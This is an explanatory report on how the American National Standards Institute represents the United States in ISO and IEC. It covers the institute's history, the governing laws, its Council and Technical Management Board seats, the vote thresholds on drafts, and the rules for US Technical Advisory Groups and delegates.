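# How ANSI represents the United States in ISO and IEC

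## What ANSI is and why it speaks for the United States

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organization that represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both publish technical standards, which are written specifications for things like the thread on a pipe, the test for a safety helmet or the format of a data file. ANSI casts the American vote when ISO members vote on a draft standard. The American member of IEC is the US National Committee (USNC), a committee of ANSI.

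ANSI is not part of the government. Groups of U.S. companies, agencies and other interested parties develop the positions it takes abroad, and federal departments participate in those groups.

### ISO, IEC and the committee they share

Neither ISO nor IEC is based on a treaty, and their members are not states. ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025), the rulebook for American participation, calls both "non-treaty" organizations. ISO is an association under the Swiss Civil Code with its seat in Geneva, and the 2026 edition of its Statutes defines it as not-for-profit and non-governmental. Its members are national standards bodies. A full member, which can vote, is called a member body. A country without a member body may register a standards body as a correspondent or subscriber member, without a vote. ISO's income comes from members' dues and publication sales, along with some fees and donations.

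Under Article 4 of ISO's Statutes, approved International Standards are recommendations, "each member remaining free either to follow or not to follow them". The United States can ignore a standard even after voting for it. However, American exporters may have to meet a standard that passed despite a US vote against it, because their customers abroad ask for it.

IEC is older than ISO. It grew out of a meeting of scientists and industrialists in St. Louis in 1904, and delegates drew up its first statutes in London in 1906. Its members are National Committees, including the USNC. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers virtually everything else.

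Computing did not fit this division well. ISO had a committee on computers and information processing, TC 97, from 1960, and ANSI, then under an earlier name, held its secretariat. IEC later had its own committee, TC 83. In 1987 the two organizations merged these into a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SD 2 History*, they did this to avoid duplicating work and to make sure that standards from either side would work together. The joint arrangement caused some trouble, since ISO and IEC had different procedures and JTC 1 had to follow both until the organizations harmonized them.

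ANSI has run the administration of JTC 1 since 1987, according to its page *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. In 1996 the committee had 25 countries as full participants and 12 as observers. In 2025 it had 49 full participants and 58 observers, with 24 subcommittees, one of which (SC 42) writes standards for artificial intelligence.

### What ANSI does, and where it came from

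ANSI is a federation whose members are businesses, professional societies, trade associations, standards developers, government agencies, and consumer and labor organizations (ANSI, 2026). It generally leaves the writing of standards to engineering societies and trade bodies. ANSI accredits these developers and decides which of their standards may be called American National Standards. Since 1970, its Board of Standards Review has made that decision, with a formal stage of public comment.

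In 1916 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers invited four other engineering societies to help set up the impartial body that became ANSI, which would coordinate standards work and clear up users' confusion about which standards to accept. The five then brought in the US Departments of War, Navy and Commerce as fellow founders, and the body began work in 1918 as the American Engineering Standards Committee. According to ANSI's own history, in its first year it had one executive, on loan from the mechanical engineers, and a budget of $7,500. It approved its first standard, for pipe threads, in 1919. The committee became the American Standards Association in 1928 and the United States of America Standards Institute in 1966, and took its present name in 1969.

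In 1926 ANSI, under an earlier name, hosted the conference that created the International Standards Association, a forerunner of ISO that was active until the Second World War. In October 1946 ANSI, then called the American Standards Association, was among the 25 national standards bodies that met in London to plan a successor. ISO began in February 1947, and its first statutes took effect once 15 of the bodies had ratified them. The United States has had the same member in ISO, under three names, since the organization began.

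The IEC side has a different history because the USNC is eleven years older than ANSI. American electrical interests formed it in 1907, the year after IEC's founding, and it was independent until 1931, when it affiliated with the American Standards Association. The association took over payment of the American dues to IEC and provided administrative support, but the two did not merge fully until 1976. According to ANSI's *USNC/IEC History*, the USNC from then on "was not an independent body" but a part of ANSI. ANSI's board and its Executive Standards Council (ExSC), which sets ANSI's rules for standards work, had to approve the USNC's operating procedures. Today the ANSI board delegates American representation in IEC to the USNC, whose own council runs it under the oversight of ANSI's Executive Committee. The USNC has its own statutes and handles IEC business itself, but ANSI is the legal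 organization behind the American vote in IEC.

Because ANSI is a private organization, it also relies on private money. In 1998 its board asked its constituents to find ways to pay for the operations they wanted ("pay to play", in ANSI's phrase), and the USNC began charging people to take part in the groups that settle US positions.

### Why a private body holds the seat

ISO admits only one body from each country. Article 3 of the Statutes reserves full membership for the national standards bodies "most broadly representative of standardization in their respective countries". A ministry or a private association can qualify if it brings together more of its country's standards work than any other body. The ISO Council, the organization's core governing body, approves applications.

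ANSI's claim under that test is fairly strong. The United States has many private standards developers, and a federation that accredits them and includes them as members is the obvious candidate to represent them all. ANSI says it serves the interests of more than 270,000 companies and organizations and 30 million professionals. Most of those people presumably have a link to ANSI only through an employer or a professional society, so the figure is better evidence of reach than of active support. The federal government was also among the founders in 1918, which helped ANSI's claim because the government never had much reason to set up a rival.

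Singapore's national standards body, Enterprise Singapore, operates under the Ministry of Trade and Industry (ANSI, 2026). A government with such an agency can decide the national position itself if it wants to. In the United States, the position must come from a process that ANSI supervises, in which a federal department is one participant among several. ANSI lists federal, state and local government entities alongside corporations and individual citizens as US National Interested Parties, who have a right to be heard on international standards.

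ANSI explains on its page *ISO Structure and Governance* that experts attend ISO committees as national delegates, and that ISO's rules require each member to take account of the range of interested parties and present a single consensus position. A chip company's engineer on the US delegation is therefore supposed to argue for the agreed US view even if the company would prefer something else. ANSI's guide for delegates describes a delegate as a representative "of the U.S. standards community", which is a more modest role than representing the United States as a state.

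### What the federal government does

Congress accepted this arrangement in the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, cited in a review of US participation in ISO and IEC (NIST, 2014). The Act leaves the representation of US interests in private international standards organizations to their private American members. The government can step in if the responsible cabinet secretary has reason to think that a member will not represent those interests adequately. The secretary notifies the member, which then has 90 days to show that it can and will. If it fails, the secretary makes other arrangements, but must still work through the member where the organization requires that. Because ISO has only one American member, in practice this power seems more like a way to press ANSI to improve than a way to replace it.

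A second law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, governs how agencies use standards. It codified a policy that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, had already issued as Circular A-119. Agencies are to prefer voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies develop through an open process, over standards the government develops itself. They may make exceptions where no suitable consensus standard exists, or where using one would be unlawful or impractical. When OMB revised the circular in 2016, it kept "reliance on private sector leadership" as the government's main strategy. It also encouraged agencies to participate fully in standards bodies "as equal parties", including by voting and serving on governing boards, but let each agency decide how much its staff may participate.

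Federal law gives ISO and IEC standards influence in the United States even though they are voluntary. Trade law requires federal agencies to consider international standards and, where appropriate, to base their own standards on them. An agency may also incorporate a private standard into a regulation by reference, and companies subject to that regulation must then comply with the standard.

NIST coordinates federal agencies' work on standards and chairs the interagency committee on standards policy. It works with ANSI under a memorandum of understanding that the two have renewed several times. In the 2003 version, NIST recognized ANSI as the US member body of ISO and the sponsor of the USNC, and ANSI recognized NIST's responsibility for coordinating federal standards activity (Quality Magazine, *NIST and ANSI Continue Partnership*, 2003). According to ANSI (2019), the main purpose of a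 later version was to improve communication between the public and private sectors and make federal agencies' participation more effective. The memorandum is evidence of how the government sees ANSI, but ANSI's seat comes from ISO.

The most recent extension that ANSI (2024) announced ran until 4 May 2026, and there seems to be no public notice of another. NIST's *Standards Update* (2026), a set of slides from June, still listed the agency's memorandum with ANSI as a way of strengthening the public-private partnership, so cooperation has probably continued.

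The government exerts its day-to-day influence mainly through federal employees, who can join a US Technical Advisory Group (US TAG) and argue and vote alongside company engineers. Each US TAG decides the American position on the work of one ISO or IEC committee.

The sharp change in federal policy toward international organizations in 2025 and 2026 has not affected the American memberships in ISO and IEC. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization to which the United States belonged. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations…* (Federal Register, 2026), the resulting memorandum of 7 January 2026, directs agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies. ISO and IEC are not among them, and the review did not cover them because both are non-governmental.

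That status may not offer complete protection. The list includes the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which has many non-governmental members, and the president's review of further findings was still open in January. But a similar order aimed at ISO would bind only executive departments and agencies. It could remove federal experts from the US TAGs, which would hurt in fields where agencies supply much of the expertise, but ANSI would remain the member and keep the vote.

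Smaller effects have already appeared. In March 2025, ANSI postponed its conference on US leadership in ISO and IEC by a year because changes in government policy and economic uncertainty were making it hard for members to attend (ANSI, 2025). But the domestic rules continue to operate. As of April 2026, the Department of Energy's page *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) still provided templates for its offices' annual reports on their use of voluntary standards.

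### From proposal to published standard

Suppose an American manufacturer wants an international standard in a field that no ISO committee covers. It sends a written request to ANSI, which invites public comment. If the ANSI ISO Council (AIC), which sets US policy in ISO, approves the proposal, ANSI submits it to ISO. ISO circulates it to all member bodies, and its Technical Management Board (TMB) decides whether to create a committee. Each country then chooses how to take part. A P-member (participating member) must vote in all the committee's formal votes and contribute to meetings, while an O-member (observing member) receives the documents and may comment and attend. The TMB assigns one P-member the secretariat, which handles the committee's administration and procedure. The P-members vote on whether to take up the proposed standard, and experts from the participating countries write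 it. Their text goes out as a Draft International Standard (DIS), on which every ISO member body may vote, even if it never joined the committee. After revisions, the member bodies vote on the final draft (FDIS), and if it passes, ISO publishes the standard. ANSI's policy is to vote on these two drafts only if an accredited US Technical Advisory Group (TAG) exists to decide the vote, although the AIC can set a position itself in exceptional circumstances.

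## What the charters of ISO and IEC give the United States

Membership gives ANSI a vote on drafts and in ISO's General Assembly. ANSI also has a seat on each of the two boards that run ISO between Assemblies, the ISO Council and the Technical Management Board (TMB). These seats depend on how much ANSI contributes compared with other members, under rules that those members can change.

### One vote in the General Assembly

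The General Assembly is ISO's highest authority and normally meets once a year. It elects the President and most of the Council, sets the annual dues and approves ISO's strategy. An ordinary decision at a meeting takes a majority of the member bodies represented there. ISO lists 133 participating members, each with one vote, so ANSI has less than 1% of the vote, the same as the smallest member body.

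The Statutes of ISO give every member body, whatever its size, the right to join committees, propose new work, and appeal decisions. A member body can appeal a committee's decision to the Technical Management Board (TMB), and a TMB decision to the Council.

An appeal may achieve only part of what the member wants. In 2026 the Australian and Canadian standards bodies appealed against a proposed guideline on managing risks and opportunities because they thought it duplicated the widely used risk management standard ISO 31000. The TMB let the work go ahead but told the drafters to deal with the overlap and report back, according to *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Ohde, 2026), a report on the June meeting by Japan's TMB member.

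### The Council seat

The Council normally meets three times a year. It approves the budget of ISO's central office, appoints the Secretary-General and elects members of the Technical Management Board (TMB). ANSI can ignore an ISO standard, but under the Statutes it must comply with the Council's decisions.

One such decision, in February 2026, concerned the sale of standards, which ANSI and many other members sell in their own countries. The Council told members to adopt four licensing principles by September, according to *第130回 ISO理事会 報告* (Noda, 2026), a Japanese report on the meeting. The principles include licensing standards for use instead of selling them outright, and restricting unauthorized use in AI systems. A fifth principle, which ties the license to the type of use, met strong objections, and the Council made it voluntary. Members with a seat on the Council could argue over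 these terms before they took effect.

Under the 2022 edition of ISO's *Rules of procedure*, the six member bodies that contribute most to ISO's operations automatically receive consecutive three-year terms on the Council. The General Assembly approves the criteria for measuring contributions. ANSI keeps its seat without an election only as long as it ranks in the top six, although it describes itself as "one of six permanent members" of the Council.

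Every other member body has to win an election within a group based on the same ranking. The 2022 Rules reserved five seats for members ranked 7th to 21st, five for those ranked 22nd to 51st, and four for the rest. An elected body can't run for re-election when its term ends. Each of the top six has only one vote on the Council, like the elected members, so their main privilege is staying on the Council without a break.

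ANSI could also lose the seat without falling in the ranking. A member that hasn't paid its dues by the end of the year loses its voting rights from 1 January, and after six months of suspension its Council seat becomes vacant. A member also loses the seat if its representative misses two meetings in a row, unless it gives an acceptable explanation. Neither seems likely for ANSI, but these conditions mean the seat isn't permanent in the ordinary sense.

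ISO issued a new edition of the Rules in 2026 and renumbered the clauses. The six automatic seats still existed in April, when Noda listed their holders as the standards bodies of the United States, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. ANSI's current term ends on 31 December 2026.

### The new ranking

A governance review in 2025 changed how ISO ranks its members. According to ISO's *List of Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly* (2025), 60% of the ranking now depends on how many dues units a member pays for, 20% on how many committee secretariats it holds (excluding those of dormant committees), and 20% on how many committees it belongs to as a P-member. ISO made the last component conditional on strict enforcement of P-members' duties, so a member shouldn't be able to climb the ranking by joining committees and then not voting.

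The resolution sets the weights but not how to turn the three counts into comparable scores. Suppose that each component is scored out of 100, with 100 going to the member with the highest count. The members and scores below are invented.

| Member | Dues units (60%) | Secretariats (20%) | P-memberships (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 95 | 73 |

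Member A's total is 60 + 8 + 12 = 80. A outranks B because it pays more dues, even though B does far more of the committee work. Suppose A and B hold the last two automatic seats and C is just outside. If A gave up all its secretariats, its total would fall to 72 and C would take its place. If A's dues score fell from 100 to 88 instead, its total would drop almost as far, to 72.8. The formula gives dues three times as much weight as secretariats.

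The General Assembly allocates the units, so a member can't simply buy a higher rank. A 2023 resolution fixed each member's number of units for 2024 to 2026. The General Assembly also set the 2026 price at CHF 4,825 per unit, so a member with 100 units would owe CHF 482,500. The 2025 resolutions don't list each member's units, so ANSI's bill can't be calculated from them. Larger economies generally have more units, so ANSI will probably stay in the top six.

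The same review added a Council seat for the lowest-ranked group from 1 January 2026. Members approved the seat by 110 votes to 1 and the new ranking by 81 to 2. The Statutes now provide for 21 voting members on the Council, but ANSI's page still lists 20. The page may be out of date, or the new seat may not have been filled yet, since ISO planned to apply the changes through its 2026 call for nominations and Noda still counted 20 sitting members in April. Once the Council is full, ANSI's share of the votes will fall from 5% to about 4.8%, and the combined share of the six largest contributors will fall from 30% to just under 29%.

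The six fall well short of controlling the Council. A decision at a Council meeting needs a majority of the members present. Under the 2022 Rules, a decision by correspondence needed at least 14 votes in favor, so the six would have needed eight others. The Rules also limited the six to two or three places on each of the Council's standing committees for strategy and finance, and they were expected to rotate.

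ISO also limits how openly ANSI can use the seat for American ends. The Council must take the interests of all ISO members into account, and each representative is supposed to act as an individual on behalf of what the Rules call "ISO's global community interests". An ANSI executive will still have American interests in mind, but this rule makes it awkward to argue from them alone.

### The Technical Management Board

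The TMB probably matters more to an American company that wants a particular standard. It creates and can dissolve technical committees, assigns their secretariats, and appoints their chairs.

The board has a chair and fifteen member bodies. Six of them hold automatic seats under a separate ranking, which the Council approves and which reflects responsibility and productivity in technical work. The Council elects the other nine for three-year terms, five from members ranked 7th to 16th and four from those ranked lower. These nine may serve two terms in a row. ANSI reports that it holds one of the six automatic seats on this board too, and it was among the fifteen members at the June 2026 meeting.

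The board tries to reach consensus when it meets. Between meetings it votes by correspondence, and its working procedures require two-thirds of the votes cast to pass a yes-or-no proposal (ISO, 2026). Members may not abstain. If all fifteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes to pass and six votes against will defeat it, so ANSI would need five allies to block one. The six automatic members could block a proposal together, but they could not pass one on their own.

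Like Council members, TMB members are supposed to represent the whole of ISO. But under the 2022 Rules, they are also supposed to take into account their duties to their "national constituencies", which gives ANSI's member a little more freedom to speak for American industry.

### IEC and the US National Committee

IEC, where the USNC is the American member, has a similar structure. Each National Committee that is a full member has one vote in the General Assembly. The IEC Board runs the organization between Assemblies, and the Standardization Management Board (SMB) does for IEC roughly what the TMB does for ISO. The Conformity Assessment Board supervises IEC's international systems for testing and certifying products. ISO writes standards for testing and certification but runs no such systems, so American manufacturers of electrical goods have an interest in IEC's certification decisions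 as well as its standards. The USNC has long had members on all three boards.

Under the USNC's council, a Technical Management Committee supervises American participation in IEC's technical work, and another committee coordinates policy on conformity assessment. The USNC's president normally represents it in IEC's General Assembly.

The United States can sometimes take part in the same decision through both ISO and IEC. In 2026 the SMB proposed a joint IEC and ISO committee on the metaverse (shared virtual environments). Ohde reports that the TMB approved it in June on condition that IEC's members agreed. ANSI had a voice in the TMB's decision, and the USNC had one in the decision by IEC's members. Having a voice in both is useful only if ANSI and the USNC take the same position, which is one practical reason for keeping the USNC inside ANSI.

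### How many votes a draft needs

For most standards, the board seats matter less than the ballots on the DIS and the FDIS. To pass either ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from the responsible committee's P-members in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions don't count.

Suppose that 50 countries vote on a draft, and 30 of them are P-members. The draft passes if at least 20 P-members vote for it and no more than 12 of the 50 countries vote against it. No country has a veto, so if the United States is a P-member and wants to stop the draft, it needs ten other P-members, or 12 other countries whether or not they are P-members, to vote against it as well.

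These thresholds are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the rulebook for technical work. A single edition for both organizations came into force on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. None of the twenty main changes that ISO (2026) announced for this edition concerns the thresholds.

The TMB changed who counts as a P-member when several committees write a standard together. Previously, only the lead committee's P-members counted toward the two-thirds test, although votes from the other committees' members did count toward the limit on votes against. In June 2026 the board decided to count the P-members of all the committees involved, with one vote per country. ISO told members that those participating through any of the committees would have "an equal and direct impact" on the result. The United States gains wherever it belongs to a partner committee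 but not to the lead one, as does any other country in that position. ANSI now has to make sure the American groups following the different committees agree on one vote.

### Secretariats

Holding a committee's secretariat is the other main route to influence. The secretariat prepares agendas, circulates drafts, organizes ballots and records the committee's decisions. The organization that holds it gets no extra vote and must act neutrally. But its staff know the project better than almost anyone and have a good deal of say over the timetable. That say matters more under the new Directives, which automatically cancel a project that doesn't reach approval within 36 months, with one extension of up to a year for an International Standard.

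The secretariat also proposes the committee's chair. ANSI runs the secretariat of JTC 1 and nominated its next chair. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026) names Laura Lindsay as chair-elect for 2026 and chair from 2027 to 2029. The new Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but do not require it, so they may not change much where a country already has a strong candidate.

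Countries often get secretariats by proposing the work. In June 2026 the TMB agreed in principle to set up a committee on responsible business practices and sustainability reporting, subject to consultation with ISO's members. Brazil, Denmark, France, India and the United Kingdom had proposed it. Ohde reports that the board assigned the main secretariat to the United Kingdom, in partnership with Brazil, and gave one subcommittee each to Denmark, France and India. If the members approve the plan, the United States, which was not one of the proposers, will have to work through committees that other countries run.

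When ISO assigns a secretariat to the United States, the AIC decides whether ANSI will run it or delegate it to an outside body, such as an engineering society or trade association. Under ANSI's international procedures, an outside body must commit to funding the work for three years. ANSI oversees its performance, and the body must give 15 months' notice if it wants to stop. This gives ANSI time to look for another American organization before the secretariat goes to a different country.

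ANSI has good reason to supervise these bodies closely. The Directives make the national member responsible for a secretariat's performance, whatever domestic arrangements it makes. ISO's own checks have been weaker. National members had to sign a service agreement that required regular performance reviews, but according to Ohde these reviews did not take place. In June 2026 the TMB asked for references to the agreement to be removed from the Directives. It decided instead to review ten priority committees, and others when there was a particular reason for concern.

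ANSI's position in ISO therefore depends partly on organizations it doesn't control. Secretariats count toward the Council ranking, and private American organizations pay for many of them. If several stopped paying and nobody replaced them, ANSI's score would fall even if its dues stayed the same.

### What the charters leave open

The rules fix the number of American votes and seats, but not how well the United States uses them. Experts in working groups debate the wording and develop much of a standard before any national ballot, so a seat on the Council is little help to a country that sends nobody to those meetings. High rank doesn't guarantee that the boards will approve a country's proposals, either. China, which has an automatic seat on the Council and a place on the TMB, asked the TMB in June 2026 for a new committee on clusters (groups of related companies in one region). The board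 refused and proposed giving the subject to an existing committee on innovation management.

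## What ANSI's rules require of US groups and delegations

ANSI's *International Procedures* govern the US Technical Advisory Groups (US TAGs) that decide how the United States votes on ISO drafts. The current edition dates from January 2025, and in December 2025 ANSI told the groups it remained in effect unchanged (ANSI, 2025).

Its Annex B sets minimum criteria that every US TAG for ISO work must meet. Annex A provides model procedures, a ready-made set of operating rules. A TAG can adopt these whole or write its own rules that satisfy Annex B.

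### How a group gets and keeps its accreditation

An organization that wants to serve as TAG Administrator for a US TAG applies to ANSI's Executive Standards Council (ExSC). ANSI normally looks to whichever body already writes American standards in the field to fill this role. The applicant must be an ANSI member, have the technical competence needed and commit to covering the costs for three years. It submits a list of proposed members and the group's operating procedures.

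ANSI then publishes a notice in *Standards Action*, its weekly bulletin, and invites comments. The applicant must try to resolve any objections and tell each objector the outcome and the reasons. The ExSC considers the application and the comments, and decides on the group, its Administrator and its first members together. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant can reapply or appeal.

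Without an accredited group, the United States can't be a P-member of the ISO committee and normally can't vote on its drafts. ANSI may register as a P-member while an application is pending, but it can keep that status only if the ExSC approves the group.

By 31 January each year, the Administrator sends ANSI a compliance form, a report on the past year and a current roster. It also certifies that the group follows ANSI's and ISO's rules. Missing the deadline may put the accreditation at risk, as ANSI warned in its December notice. The Administrator must forward any complaint about how it runs the group, along with its reply.

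The ExSC may audit a group's ballots, records and handling of objections, but the rules set no schedule for audits. In an ordinary year, ANSI probably relies mostly on the Administrator's own certification and on complaints. When the ExSC finds a problem, it sets a deadline for fixing it. If the group misses the deadline, the ExSC announces that it intends to withdraw accreditation, and can do so after 30 days' written notice.

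A group can also lose its accreditation if its Administrator quits, which takes only three months' notice. Two-thirds of the total voting membership, excluding abstentions, must approve a successor, even if the group's leaders and the Administrator have agreed on one, so an unreturned ballot has the same effect as a vote against the change. If the vote falls short and the old Administrator won't stay, the ExSC withdraws the accreditation.

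### Who can join

Membership is open to every US National Interested Party. The term covers organizations based in the United States, US branches of foreign companies, US government entities at any level, and US citizens and permanent residents, as long as they have a direct and material interest in the work.

The American branch of a foreign company, such as a German or Chinese manufacturer, can join a US TAG and vote on the American position if it is authorized to do business in a US state or territory. A foreign engineer on a temporary visa doesn't qualify as an individual, but could presumably represent an American employer that qualifies. Employees of other countries' ISO or IEC members can't join.

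A group can't require its members to belong to ANSI, the Administrator's organization or any other body, and it can't impose unreasonable technical qualifications or "undue financial barriers." Administrators may charge fees, but ANSI requires them to have a procedure for applicants to request a waiver or reduction.

The Administrator still has some discretion over who gets a vote. It may set a reasonable limit on the group's size and suggest that an applicant seek representation through an existing member with similar interests. Both powers help keep a group workable, but the Administrator may be a trade association with interests of its own. An applicant it turns down can appeal, first within the group and then to the ExSC. People who only want to follow the work can become observers, who may comment but not vote.

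The Administrator must also give outsiders, on request, a roster of the members who decide the American position, with each member's name, affiliation and interest category. For members who take part as individuals, the Administrator must name any sponsor that pays for their participation.

### Balance without a number

Each member belongs to an interest category. The Administrator must consider at least the producer, user and general interest categories. It may add narrower ones, such as labor, insurance or testing laboratories, but not to avoid the balance requirement. Consultants normally go into the category of whoever they represent, so a consultant working for a manufacturer counts as a producer.

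Under Annex B, no single interest may dominate the process. A "reasonable balance" among the categories normally satisfies this rule, but Annex B does not define that balance in numbers. No one has to test for dominance unless a US National Interested Party claims in writing that one category dominated the development of the US position.

ANSI's rules for domestic standards are more specific. Its *Essential Requirements*, the rulebook for American National Standards, gives two benchmarks for the body that approves a standard. No category should make up more than a third of the members when the standard concerns safety, or a majority when it doesn't. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition was still in effect.

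Suppose the 30 members of a US TAG are 14 producers, 8 users and 8 general-interest members. Under the domestic benchmarks, 14 producers would be acceptable for an ordinary standard but too many for a safety standard, where the limit would be 10. In a US TAG, this mix becomes a formal issue only if someone complains.

The difference matters because US positions on technical matters need two-thirds of the votes. If all 30 members vote, 11 votes against can block a position. A category with 10 members can't do that alone, but the 14 producers could block any position they all opposed.

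A reasonable argument for the looser rule is that few users in a specialized field may be willing to pay for years of committee work, so a strict limit could leave the United States with no group and therefore no vote. But the looser rule relies on the people with the fewest seats to notice a problem.

### How a group reaches a position

Under the model procedures, a member can vote yes, yes with comments, no with reasons, or abstain with a reason. A US position on a technical matter needs the support of at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions.

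In the same 30-member group, a ballot to approve a draft might get 16 yes votes, 8 no votes, 4 abstentions and no reply from 2 members. Only the 24 yes and no votes count, and 16 is exactly two-thirds of 24, so the ballot passes with the support of just over half the group.

If one of the 16 had voted no instead, the ballot would have failed with 15 votes to 9, or 62.5%. The Chair or the Administrator could then extend the voting period. Even if both silent members voted yes, the total would be 17 of 26, still just short. For the ballot to pass, one of the abstainers would also have to vote yes, making it 18 of 27.

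A group needs a two-thirds vote to oppose a draft, just as it does to support one. Under the guidelines in Annex B, a group that can't reach two-thirds for either position should abstain. A minority of just over a third can therefore stop the United States from supporting a draft but can't make it oppose one. ISO leaves abstentions out of its count, so a deadlocked group has no influence on the result.

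If a group votes at a meeting without a majority of its voting members present, it must confirm the result by ballot. The two-thirds rule sets no minimum turnout for the ballot, so in principle 4 votes to 2 would be enough in the 30-member group if everyone else abstained. Such a result could be challenged, though, because Annex B defines consensus as "substantial agreement" among US National Interested Parties.

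Annex B also has guidelines on which way to vote, based mostly on how the draft compares with any existing American standard. That can be an American National Standard or, if there is none, another standard in general use in the United States.

| Situation | US vote |
|---|---|
| The American standard and the draft are equivalent | Yes |
| The draft has different or stricter requirements, and the US consensus accepts them | Yes |
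| The draft has different or stricter requirements, and the US consensus rejects them | No |
| The American standard is different or stricter but should change to match the draft | Yes |
| The American standard is different or stricter and must stay that way | No |
| The American standard must stay that way, but the draft is the best agreement possible for now | Abstain and explain |
| There is no American standard, and the draft could be the basis for one | Yes |
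| There is no American standard, and the draft is technically unacceptable | No |
| There is no American standard, and the draft creates a needless trade barrier or impedes innovation | No |
| There is no American standard, and the draft is of little interest to the United States | Abstain |
| There is no US consensus | Abstain |

These are defaults, and ANSI calls firm rules "presumptuous and unworkable in many cases". For example, a group still has to judge whether a trade barrier is needless, and its members may disagree. If a draft would help some American companies and hurt others, the group could easily end up abstaining.

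The United States must give its reasons whenever it votes no. ISO doesn't count a negative vote that has no justification, according to ANSI's *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings*.

### Objections and appeals

Before a position goes to ANSI, the group must address any objections, including those from members of the public who saw the draft listed in *Standards Action*. The Chair decides whether to discuss them at a meeting, by telephone or in writing. The group must make a "concerted effort" to resolve them and give each objector a reasoned reply. It must also tell all members about unresolved objections and any material change to the position, so they can change their votes. In the example, one persuasive objection from the 8 opponents could reverse the result.

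The Administrator then sends the position to ANSI with a summary of the votes, the unresolved objections and the objectors' names.

Someone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal. Under the model procedures, appeals concern procedure, including whether a technical issue got due process. An engineer who only thinks the group chose the wrong test method has no grounds for appeal, but one whose objection the group ignored probably does.

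The appellant must file a written complaint with the Administrator within 15 working days of learning of the action. The Administrator has 21 calendar days to answer. An appellant who isn't satisfied with the answer has another 15 days to say so, and the Administrator then schedules a hearing with at least 15 days' notice. A three-person panel issues a written decision within 30 days of the hearing and can send the matter back to the group or the Administrator.

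The group's Chair appoints the panel. Nobody who was directly involved in the dispute, voted on the issue, or stands to gain or lose from the decision may serve. At least two panelists must be acceptable to the appellant and at least two to the Administrator. If the parties can't agree within 15 days, the Chair may appoint an impartial panel without their approval. This is a weak point because the Administrator defends the case and also appoints the Chair, subject to a majority vote of the group.

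ANSI normally won't take a case until the appellant has used the group's own appeals procedure. An appellant who loses there can go to ANSI's Executive Standards Council (ExSC), and the ANSI Appeals Board hears final appeals.

Timing is a bigger problem. If everyone uses the full time allowed and the hearing takes place on the earliest possible date, the first stage of an appeal takes about 102 days, but ISO's ballot on a final draft lasts only eight weeks. ANSI therefore expects people to complain early, and an appeal doesn't automatically delay a vote if waiting would make the United States miss ISO's deadline.

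The Chair and the appeals officers can set a faster schedule when a deadline is close, but they must still consider the written arguments fully and fairly. The automatic rule stops a member from blocking a US vote just by filing an appeal near the deadline, but it also means that someone with a good case may win after ANSI has already voted.

### When an American standard goes to ISO

Different voting rules apply when the draft before ISO began as an American standard. Some American standards developers have ANSI-approved partnership agreements with ISO for bringing their standards into the international system. Whether or not it has such an agreement, a developer that plans to submit a proposed American National Standard to ISO or JTC 1 must give public notice of that plan.

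ANSI expects the relevant US TAG to raise any concerns while the developer is still working on the American standard. If the standard later goes to an international ballot, "the U.S. position will be to support its approval".

Other countries would have little reason to accept an American proposal that the United States voted against. Early comments are also more useful to the developer, who can still change the text easily.

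But the expectation could restrict how a group votes. Its members may include users or companies that took no part in the domestic work, new evidence may appear between the two votes, and the text may change on its way through ISO. The model procedures contain no exception to the two-thirds rule for these drafts, so a group would still have to approve the yes vote, and the guidelines would still favor a no vote if the requirements had become unacceptable. It seems best to read the expectation as strong pressure to support the standard, which weakens as the text or the evidence changes.

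A developer with a partnership agreement must get the group's approval before submitting an existing American National Standard to ISO.

### What delegates may do

Before an international meeting, the US TAG agrees on positions on the agenda items. It also names the delegates and a head of delegation, who casts the US vote. At the meeting, delegates speak for the agreed US position, even though their employers usually pay for the trip.

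The group tells the delegation how much flexibility it has on each position, and delegates can negotiate within those limits. They must settle disagreements in private and may not distance themselves from the official position in front of other countries.

If an issue comes up that the position doesn't clearly cover, the head of delegation can ask for a recess to consult the other delegates. If they are still unsure, the delegation can say it needs more time and suggest a later meeting or a decision by correspondence. If the delegation offers to host a meeting or take on a secretariat, ANSI must confirm the offer afterwards. The delegation may not hold its own press conference.

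ANSI also advises delegates not to argue that other countries should accept an American practice because the United States had it first or makes more of the product. When the United States has already raised many issues, ANSI says it can be better for an ally to make a proposal and for the US delegates to agree with it.

The rules are looser for working groups, where experts draft the text. The US TAG approves the American experts, but they act in a personal capacity and don't necessarily represent the US position. ANSI strongly encourages them to follow the US position where possible, but an American expert could still help write a clause that the US TAG later votes against.

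### How the rules differ for IEC

The same broad principles apply to IEC. ANSI describes the US groups for IEC committees as open to all interested US parties and not dominated by any single interest. But the US National Committee (USNC) runs these groups, and the ExSC doesn't accredit them.

Under the USNC's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2026), its Technical Management Committee designates the US TAG for each IEC committee in which the United States takes part. The Technical Management Committee also approves the TAG's Administrator and its Technical Advisor, who leads the TAG, and can remove either for good cause. TAGs follow the USNC's model procedures or comparable rules that the Technical Management Committee has approved.

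Those model procedures are being revised slowly. In January 2025, the USNC reported that a subcommittee had finished reviewing comments on a new version (USNC, 2025). In October, the USNC's form for appointing experts still quoted the June 2019 edition (USNC, 2025). The application includes a résumé, a letter of support from the applicant's employer and a vote of approval by the US TAG. The employer's letter could be awkward for independent experts, although the form doesn't exclude them.

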